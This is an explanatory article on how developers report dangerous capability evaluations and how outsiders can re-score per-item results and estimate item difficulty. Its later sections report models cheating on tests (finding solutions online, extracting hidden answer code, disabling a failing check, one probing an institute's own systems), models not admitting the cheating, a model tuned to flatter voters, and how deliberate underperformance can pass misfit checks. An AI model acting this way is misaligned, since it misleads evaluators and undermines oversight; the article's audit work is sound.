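# Publishing per-item results of dangerous capability evaluations

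## What per-item results contain and what developers publish now

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Many leading AI developers have committed to running these tests regularly. Several publish the outcome in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which describes a model and its safety tests. Each test consists of items, which are individual questions or tasks. The model report usually gives an aggregate score, such as the percentage of items the model passed. Per-item results show what the model did on each item and how the grader scored it.

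Items take several forms, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a model released in September, has examples of the main ones. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from fixed options. OpenAI used 322 such questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, to test knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model passes only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. An open-answer item requires a short written reply. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols in this form to make them harder. In an agent task, the model works on a computer with tools, sometimes for hours. One of OpenAI's sets has 22 tasks in which the model must break into isolated software and retrieve a secret string as proof.

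The grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether a response passes. A short program can check a multiple-choice answer or a secret string. Open-ended answers need a human expert or another AI model, and either can make mistakes.

Developers usually want high scores on AI tests, but on a dangerous capability test a low score is more convenient, because a high one can oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, it encrypted the model's files, isolated its systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which took significant computing power. The company that has to take such measures often also chooses the test, runs it and writes the report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites cases from other industries with similar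 conditions, in which Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years. These cases are evidence only about motive, and OpenAI did reach the inconvenient conclusion about Astra. Still, an outsider with limited time should look first for reasons a model's true capability might be higher than its score. One such reason is weak elicitation, meaning too little of the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that bring out a model's full ability.

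### One item and its record

The following item is invented and harmless, but its form is that of the laboratory troubleshooting questions.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item text | A baker stirs dried yeast into water at 75 °C, waits ten minutes, then adds flour and salt. Two hours later the dough has not risen. What went wrong, and what should the baker do instead? |
| Reference answer | The hot water killed the yeast. Use water at 35–40 °C. |
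| Prompt and settings | Exact model version; instruction to answer in three sentences or fewer; no tools; length limit; safeguards switched on |
| Response | The water was too hot and killed the yeast. Let it cool to about 100 °F before adding the yeast. |
| Score | 0 |
| Grader's reason | Cause correct. Temperature of 100 is outside the range 35–40. |
| Attempts | Three, with scores of 0, 0 and 1; this is the first |

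The model's answer is right, because 100 °F is about 38 °C, but the grader ignored the unit. McCaslin and colleagues mention that a capable model can score low when the grading scheme does not allow for other units. To catch this error, a reader needs the response, the reference answer and the grader's reason side by side.

The row for attempts also matters, because a model that passes once in three attempts gets a third of a point if the evaluator averages them and a full point if the evaluator takes the best. Evaluators use both conventions. OpenAI pools what the model achieved over five attempts on one cyber test, and on another it reports both the result of a single attempt and the best of four.

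For an agent task, a transcript replaces the short response. It is the full log of the attempt, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their outputs. Transcripts can be very long. Astra, for example, worked for 29 hours, with up to 64 subordinate agents available to it, before it first broke into a web browser in OpenAI's laboratory. Keeping only the scores of several models leaves a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item.

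### From 100 records to one percentage

Suppose the bread test has 100 items, the model gets one attempt at each, and the developer decided beforehand that a score of 60% would be cause for concern. The model passes 47 items. The model report gives the score as 47%, and the reader concludes that the model is well below the 60% threshold.

Of the 53 failures, 37 were wrong answers, nine were refusals, five were right answers that the grader rejected, and two were responses that ran into the length limit. If the developer corrects the five grades and counts the refusals as passes, on the cautious assumption that a determined user could get round them, the same model's score rises from 47% to 61%. The aggregate score also doesn't show which items the model passed, and there are about 8 × 10²⁸ ways to pass 47 items out of 100. A model that fails only the hardest questions can get the same score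 as one that fails a whole topic, though the two would be of very different use to someone planning harm.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of practical know-how for making biological weapons, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as its threshold. With refusals and evasive answers counted as passes, the score was 90%. These scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so whether the model crossed the threshold depended on how 16 questions were scored. OpenAI published both figures and treated the higher one as a cautious upper bound, which is good practice. Readers still cannot tell which 16 questions these were, or whether the model would have known the answers.

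SecureBio, which also tested Astra, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. That rule would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%, on OpenAI's 60 questions. Anyone with the per-item results could apply whichever rule they thought right.

### The argument for release, and a reporting standard

The argument for publishing per-item results is older than most dangerous capability evaluations. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues asked researchers to publish every recorded result for each system on each item, and information about the items. Their best-known example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Breaking down the results showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another case, an AI system beat six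 radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed cancers that all six had found.

Burnell and colleagues cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. They attributed this to the work of cleaning and documenting the data, the lack of reward for it, and researchers' fear that others would find flaws in their systems or publish first. They also warned that some patterns will appear by chance if analysts divide the results into small enough groups.

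Their article applies only in part to dangerous capabilities. They were concerned about systems that fail, in a car or a hospital, whereas dangerous capability evaluations address the worry that a system will succeed at a harmful task. The text of an item or a good answer to it may itself be hazardous. They accepted exceptions for privacy and practical constraints but did not discuss misuse. They also argued that bare results remain useful to other researchers as long as the test itself is obtainable, but many of the tests discussed here are not.

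The most detailed standard written specifically for these evaluations asks for much less. McCaslin and colleagues, who work at research organisations including GovAI and METR, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria and covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capability. For each test a model report should contain, among other things:

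- one example item with a sample answer, redacted if necessary, and a statement of whether it is typical of the test
- the number of items, and how the developer chose them if it used only part of a longer test
- the scoring method, the source of the answer key, and how well graders agreed with one another
- the model version, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation methods
- average or maximum scores, a measure of statistical uncertainty and the number of runs
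- a comparison with human experts, or a reason for leaving it out

The standard lets developers withhold hazardous details if they share those details with an independent third party that vouches for them. It does not call for the score on each item, and it encourages but does not require a plot of how scores were distributed across runs. Leaving out item scores fits the goals of McCaslin and colleagues, who wanted a standard that busy safety teams could meet with a few sentences per criterion and that would not push anyone into a dangerous disclosure.

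It does leave a gap, as the bread test shows. With 47 passes out of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 57%. A developer that published this interval would satisfy the criterion on uncertainty, but the corrected score of 61% would still lie outside it, because the interval accounts for luck in the choice of items and not for grading errors such as misreading Fahrenheit.

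### How model reports measured up in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them judged each criterion independently, and the group then settled disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finalising them.

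OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on one test in the o3 report, and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also took the best performance by any developer on each criterion, and found that 16 of 23 were at least partly met, eight of them fully. No developer met the other seven, which included providing an example item, so outsiders could not see a single question from the chemical and biological tests in these reports, let alone results for each question. One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether it required recalling facts or planning.

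An example from the o3 report shows how a total can hide progress between models. On SecureBio's virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which a model must identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. (SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI ran the test.)

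Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, all from companies that were already among the more open. They concede that others could score some criteria differently. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, was more critical. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that the published scores often looked high and that the companies seldom explained why those scores indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain in its report why the model still fell short of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human comparison.

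Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of weak elicitation. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated its result on a test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. On part of another such test, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when the evaluator METR tested it, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman said these examples were cherry-picked because public information did not allow a systematic analysis, and added that Meta's model was not dangerous.

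No one identified as speaking for a developer replied to the post. One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that current tests overstate how useful a model would be in practice because they don't require long memory or learning on the job.

Per-item results would help with only half of this criticism. An outsider could use them to count the attempts in which a model gave up early or lost marks for formatting, and to recalculate a score under a different rule for attempts. Developers would still need to argue how much danger a given score implies, and they can publish that argument without releasing any items.

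### Model reports in late 2026

OpenAI has since published more of its reasoning. In the Astra report, it gives a threshold for each of its current biological tests and explains how it arrived at the number. For example, the threshold on the open-answer protocol questions is 54%, which one in five of the PhD scientists who took the test would exceed. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as passes. OpenAI admits that thresholds for some newer tests are difficult to set and describes its figures as preliminary. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests used to assess each capability level from "additional informational assessments". This partly meets another of STREAM's requests, that developers state which tests influence the safety decision.

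The Astra report has no table of scores by item for these evaluations. The most detailed breakdown it regularly gives is by category. On the 22 break-in tasks, Astra succeeded on four of five targets of one type, five of fourteen of a second and one of three of a third. OpenAI occasionally describes a single item. In one, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI says this suggests that the model's perfect score on that test may be inflated. This error, unlike the earlier one, overstates the model's ability, but it was also found by looking at a single item.

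Outside testers add some detail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant of the model, with the system-level filters off, rarely refused requests on a test of evading DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. SecureBio describes the variants as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a per-item record is of little use unless it states which safeguards were active. Other reviewers work from what the developers publish. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside examination of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, includes the qualifier "to our knowledge" even when naming the most recent automated test.

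Some faults in a test don't show up even in a complete table of scores. OpenAI has retired a test in which a model had to find the one protein among five that binds to a target, without being told there was only one. Its staff found from the transcripts that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

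## Re-scoring the answers

OpenAI's staff found the "single_true" label because they could read the transcripts. An outsider who holds transcripts or responses can look for similar faults, and can grade the answers again to see how much the aggregate score depended on the grader, the test software and the scoring rules. For each item the outsider needs the question, the reference answer or grading rubric, the response and the original score. The procedure has six steps:

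1. Apply the stated grader again. This should reproduce the published score. If it doesn't, the developer has made a mistake or left out a rule, though an AI grader may also change some verdicts from one run to the next.
2. Apply a second grader, such as a human expert or a different AI model, without showing it the first grader's verdicts.
3. Measure how far the two graders agree, and read the responses on which they differ.
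4. Sort the failures by cause: wrong answer, refusal, unreadable format, cut-off run or broken test environment.
5. Sort the passes by cause: real solution, cheating, or a weak checker that accepted an answer that doesn't solve the task.
6. Recompute the score under each reasonable treatment of the doubtful items.

For the third step, the plain percentage of agreement can mislead, because two graders who fail nearly every response will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025), a toolkit for comparing the style of AI models, defines it as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If the first grader passes 40 of 100 responses, the second passes 45, and both pass the same 38 and fail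 the same 53, they agree on 91. Chance alone would give 51% agreement (0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.55), so κ is 0.40 / 0.49, or about 0.82.

Graders can agree perfectly, with a κ of 1, and still be wrong. For example, two AI graders using the same rubric could both overlook the Fahrenheit answer in the bread test.

### Three scores from one record

If a model passes 40 of 100 items, its 60 failures might be 37 wrong answers, 12 refusals, six answers in a format the grader couldn't read, and five runs that hit a time or length limit. Nobody would know whether the model could have passed the 23 items in the last three groups.

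| Treatment of the 23 items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 / 77 | 51.9% |
| Count them as passes | 63 / 100 | 63% |

The 40% is an accurate record of how often the model gave an accepted answer under these conditions. The 51.9% rests on the assumption that the model would have done as well on the 23 items as on the other 77. That assumption is doubtful for refusals in particular, since a model is most likely to refuse the items that look most dangerous, and these may be easier or harder than the rest.

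A developer who claims that the model lacks an ability should rely on the 63%. If the threshold for concern is 60%, the record doesn't support the claim, because the model may have been able to pass enough of the 23 open items to cross it. The developer or an outsider can then try to lower the ceiling. If a person reads the six unreadable answers and finds four right and two wrong, the model has 44 passes and 17 open items, and the ceiling falls to 61%. If someone with access to the model then reruns the five cut-off items with a higher limit and it passes one, the ceiling falls to 57%, and the claim holds even if the model could have answered every refused item correctly. The claim still depends on the grader having been right to fail the 37 wrong answers, so the second grader should check those too.

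Someone who claims that the model does have the ability should start with the 40 passes and remove any that came from cheating or a weak checker.

METR (2026) faced a similar choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its estimates differed by a factor of more than 20. METR was estimating the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's usual method counts such runs as failures and gave 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

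This case does concern dangerous capabilities, since METR was judging whether the model could automate AI research. METR trusted none of the three figures, and concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model could not fully automate that research. A run in which the model cheated is weak evidence about whether it can do the task, because the model didn't do the task as intended but might have been able to if it had found no shortcut.

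### Failures that hide ability

The clearest example of refusals distorting a dangerous capability evaluation is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025), which covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 private hacking tasks. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it usually typed them into the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A table of scores would have shown those refusals only as failures. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

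Three other models worked on a task for a while, then wrote that it was impossible or asked the user for help, and stopped using their tools. Searching for stock phrases catches open refusals but can miss this behaviour, so the institute also had an AI model label individual messages.

Unreadable answers are often easier to deal with. In April 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the combined score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, while that of the larger Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. These were general tests, so they are only an analogy for dangerous capability evaluations, but they show that a standard allowance can't correct for formatting, because even two models from one family lost very different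 numbers of points to it.

Another log analysis, which is also only an analogy, provides evidence on broken test environments. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine tests of coding, web use, scientific work and customer service, for about $40,000. They shared all the logs and left cybersecurity for future work. They used a tool that searches transcripts with AI models to examine 1,634 attempts on three of the tests. In roughly 40% of the failed attempts, the agent met at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On two of the tests, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failures.

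The presence of barriers in 40% of the failures does not show that they caused those failures. On two of the tests, agents made at least one tool error in almost every run, including the successful ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise analysts to compare how often a problem occurs in passes and in failures, and to avoid causal claims without an experiment. The obvious one is to repair the environment and run the item again.

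Sometimes the item itself is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues studied 50 customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench Airline test, using results from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that nearly every model failed and tasks that stronger models failed relatively often. AI judges then read the instructions, transcript, submission and reference answer, without seeing the score, and assessed whether the model deserved to pass. The researchers checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50, including reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions and database errors.

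Dropping the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Almost all of this rise comes from the smaller denominator, since the first figure is about ten tasks out of 50 and the second is ten out of 25. In the original score, faulty tasks had counted as tasks the models couldn't do. Anyone who drops items from a dangerous capability evaluation should check whether the threshold still makes sense for the remaining items.

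### Passes that overstate ability

A false pass makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so it seldom helps a developer who wants to avoid new safeguards. But it can still hide a problem if it inflates an earlier model's score, because a later model's progress will then look smaller.

The best example of outsiders re-scoring published answers comes from ordinary programming. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, and the model passes if its patch (a change to the code) satisfies the project's tests. Many of the teams on its leaderboards had put their patches in a public archive. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write further tests, then ran them on the patches that had passed and on the patches that human developers had written. Where a model's patch and the human one behaved differently, two of the researchers read the code and decided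 whether the original tests had been too weak. In one item, a function had to cope with missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test covered only the case where both had gaps.

Yu and colleagues found 36 items with inadequate tests. On the weak items in SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 items, 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 items that professional developers had already checked, 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong. They also repaired the program that read the test logs, which had misread some test names that ran over two lines. Together the changes exposed 345 false passes and altered 18 of 44 rankings on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified leaderboard. The two leading agents on Verified, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6% after re-scoring.

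The individual scores moved much less than the rankings. No agent on the Lite leaderboard lost more than 2.7 percentage points, and a drop of that size would matter for a safety threshold only if the score was already close to it. Yu and colleagues re-tested only patches that had passed, so scores could only fall. Someone who suspects that a developer has understated a dangerous capability should start by re-testing the failures instead.

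Checking is weak in a different way on LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there. After users raised questions, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. Readers noticed long answers full of formatting and emojis. A commenter quoted in the newsletter thezvi complained that nearly every answer opened by praising the question, and that voters had preferred some wrong answers to correct ones. Meta's public version of Maverick later ranked 32nd.

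Findeis and colleagues used the same release to measure the difference. They gave the prompts to the public version of Maverick and had another AI model compare its answers with the released answers from the experimental version. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a value near 1 means that a trait almost always identifies the experimental version, length scored 0.97 and enthusiasm 0.95. They did this without access to the experimental version itself. The case does not involve dangerous capabilities, but the same method could show that a developer had tested one variant of a model and released another.

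Two government institutes have looked for false passes in evaluations of dangerous cyber capabilities. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own older transcripts for cheating and published the results in December 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, it found that GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. On 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a specified software flaw, several models produced the required effect without exploiting that flaw. GPT-4o, for instance, was supposed to send a crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. CAISI also found a few cases on SWE-bench Verified, including one in which o4-mini got past a failing check by switching it off.

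Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's results, but attempts were common. Every model tried at least once to guess the secret string in a Cybench challenge, and none succeeded. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers more recent models, all of which had tried to cheat on some of the institute's cyber tasks. On one task that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published figures.

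Developers have been less consistent. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on hacking tasks, notes that Anthropic removed cheated attempts from the software engineering scores for Claude Opus 4.7 but did not audit the cyber scores in the same way. OpenAI reported cyber scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 without correcting them for cheating.

Some people object that a model that finds an unexpected shortcut has still shown ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test should predict what a model will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may work only in the test. Their argument is convincing for customer service but less so for hacking, where some shortcuts are real attacks. Flooding a server is one, though it is crude and other shortcuts, such as copying a solution from a website, show little skill. In a cyber evaluation, it is better to report such passes separately, with a description,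 than to re-score them as failures.

### AI models as reviewers

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used AI reviewers because it had too many transcripts for people to read them all. For each test, staff wrote a rubric of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Three AI reviewers received the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. Each rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that cheating had occurred and cited the relevant messages. CAISI counted a detection if the average rating was at least 5, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported.

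Several lessons from this work would help an outsider. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that the software missed. CAISI used disagreements between AI reviewers to find unclear rules in the rubric. The reviewers also struggled to tell from a transcript whether the model had succeeded, so CAISI began giving them the outcome. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), written jointly by CAISI, UK AISI and other evaluators, is a fuller guide.

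AI reviewers also make mistakes. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cheating, and UK AISI describes its rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds for the same reason. Asking the tested model whether it cheated can't replace this review. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

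Critics of log analysis say that an AI model used to check another would itself need checking, and that the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. That is plausible, and outsiders needn't take it on trust if evaluators follow their recommendation to compare the AI reviewer's labels with human ones, on transcripts that nobody used to develop the rubric, and report the error rates. If the purpose is to show that a model lacks an ability, the important error rate is the share of hidden successes and spurious failures that the reviewer misses.

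### Limits of re-scoring

No one can re-grade an answer from its score alone. Yu and colleagues had to leave out every coding agent whose makers had not published its patches, and an outsider with only a score matrix for a biology test would likewise be unable to re-grade the answers. Re-scoring also does not reveal whether the developer left items out of the release.

An outsider who has the responses may still lack the rubric. Experts write the rubrics for many biological tests, and a developer may keep them secret because they contain the answers. Another expert could grade the responses without the rubric, but a different score might then reflect a different standard rather than a mistake in the original grading. Secrecy also makes automated review less reliable. On hacking challenges, CAISI's AI reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating until staff gave them the intended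 solutions. CAISI suggests that test makers could share these on request.

So far, outsiders have mostly re-scored programming and chat tests. CAISI, UK AISI and METR each reviewed tests they had run themselves, with full access to the records. CAISI also read transcripts that other evaluators had posted for SWE-bench Verified and discovered that those evaluators had run the test without internet access, while the models in its own tests had been online.

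Re-scoring cannot make up for weak elicitation. UK AISI set the reasoning models in its hacking study to a high level of reasoning, but two models from one developer hardly used it. Three models from the other developer often failed to call a tool when they should have, and the institute thought different prompts might help. The transcripts showed both problems, but someone would have to run the tasks again to find out what the models could have done without them.

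## Estimating item difficulty and model ability

A developer that keeps its questions and answers secret can still publish a score matrix. Nobody can re-grade answers from it, but outsiders can use it to estimate each item's difficulty and each model's ability, and to spot results that fit badly with the rest. Exam designers have used these methods on students' scores for decades.

The matrix below is invented. A 1 is a pass and a 0 is a failure.

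| Model | Item 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Share passing | 83% | 83% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% | |

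The share of models that pass an item is the simplest measure of its difficulty. Five of the six models pass item 1, but only one passes item 8. The share depends on which models took the test, so figures from different groups of models are not comparable.

The other basic statistic is the item's correlation with the rest of the test. The analyst leaves the item out of each model's total, then checks whether the models that pass it have higher totals than those that fail it. The models that pass item 6 average 4.7 on the other seven items and those that fail it average 3, which gives a correlation of 0.62. For item 8 the correlation is −0.29. A correlation near or below zero is a reason to check the item for a wrong answer key, unclear wording or a skill that the other items don't need. But only model D passed item 8, so the negative correlation may come from D's unusual results and not from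 a flaw in the item.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the models together. Its standard formula is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability past that point. Software searches for the values of θ, a and b that make the observed matrix most probable. The scale has no natural unit, so analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

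For a model with θ = 1 and an item with a = 1.5, the chance of passing is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82, if b = 0, and 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or 0.18, if b = 2. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the two chances would be 0.62 and 0.38, and a pass or a failure would provide much less information about the model. On multiple-choice tests, a weak model can also pass by guessing, and a three-parameter version of the formula accounts for that.

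Estimating item difficulty and model ability has two advantages over reporting a percentage. Models that took different versions of a test can be compared on one scale, as long as the versions share enough items. Outsiders can also see what sort of progress a new model has made. Passing three more items is more worrying if those three are the hardest in the test and no earlier model passed them.

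### When a model fails easy items and passes hard ones

Models C and D in the invented matrix both score 50%. C passes the three easiest items and one harder one, while D fails the two easiest and passes the two hardest.

A misfit statistic measures how surprising such a pattern is. A common one, outfit, averages the odds against each result that occurred. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of passing an item and the model fails, the odds against that result were 9 to 1, so the item counts as 9. If the model passes, the item counts as one ninth, or about 0.11. A model that behaves as the formula predicts will average about 1.

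Six models are too few to fit the formula. Suppose instead that the difficulties come from earlier tests of many other models, and that they imply the following chances for a model with four passes:

| | Item 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Odds against C's result | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
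| Odds against D's result | 9 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 9 | 3.69 |

C's result is ordinary. A model with these chances would reach D's 3.69 about once in 2,000 tests. Anyone who checks hundreds of models will meet some odd patterns by chance, but D deserves a closer look. The statistic cannot tell an analyst which of these causes is responsible:

| Pattern | Innocent causes | Troubling causes |
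|---|---|---|
| Fails easy items | The model refused them; a tool broke; the model lacks one skill that these items need | The model failed on purpose; the developer used weaker elicitation on these items |
| Passes hard items | The model is strong in a specialist subject; it guessed well | The answers were in its training data; it cheated |

Someone has to read the responses to find out. A developer that had published only the matrix could answer a question about D by showing a reviewer D's responses to items 1, 2, 7 and 8.

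A misfit statistic is much less useful for detecting understated capability, which is the main suspicion in these evaluations. If model A deliberately failed items 5, 6 and 7, its row would become four passes followed by four failures. The average odds would be 0.32, so A would fit the formula better than C does. A model with these chances would produce exactly that row about 12% of the time, so nobody would have a reason to query it. Weak elicitation that lowers results on every item can look equally normal. Misfit analysis catches clumsy or uneven understatement, but a good fit is not evidence that the developer elicited the model's full ability.

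### Item statistics from general AI tests

Most of the evidence on how well these methods work for AI models comes from tests of general knowledge and reasoning. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, in a shared data format. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

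OpenEval calculates the two basic statistics for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using 66 older models, and for its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 newer ones. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest of the test. Others had correlations near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these items than weaker models did.

The hardest items were the least informative. Fewer than 20% of models passed each of the 144 hardest MMLU items, out of 567. The average correlation on these items was −0.02, so strong models had no advantage. Random guessing would have done better, because MMLU questions have four options. Some of these items probably contain traps or have wrong answer keys. The same fault in a dangerous capability evaluation would limit the maximum score, and a model might stay below the threshold for concern because the hardest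 items were broken.

The researchers checked whether their estimates depended on the choice of models. They enlarged the MMLU-Pro group to 122 models and left out each developer's models in turn. For the five developers with the most models, the new item statistics correlated with the old ones at more than 0.98. The ranking of items was therefore stable, but the figure for a single item was less precise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 72 models at random, the 90% interval for an item's correlation with the rest of the test was 0.23 wide on average.

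OpenEval examined a test of simple deduction, Task 15 of a set called bAbI. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that the same models tend to pass or fail together. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, nearly all the "wolf" items formed another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items formed a third. If the test measured only deduction, the groups should not have depended on which animal was the answer, so part of what separated the models was a tendency to name particular animals.

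An outsider with only a score matrix could have found the three groups, but explaining them required the reference answers. For a biological test, a developer could help outsiders explain such groups by publishing a harmless label for each item, such as its topic or answer format.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has published a related method in report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report uses generalised linear mixed models to analyse the results of 22 AI models on three general tests. The simplest mixed model of this type is the formula above with the same discrimination for every item, and it treats the items as a sample from a larger population of similar ones.

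Keller and colleagues say a percentage can mean either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, or generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. A developer that says its model cannot help with biological weapons is making a claim about generalised accuracy, since real users will not restrict themselves to the test questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because a different set of test questions might have given a different result. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods did, but they required more assumptions.

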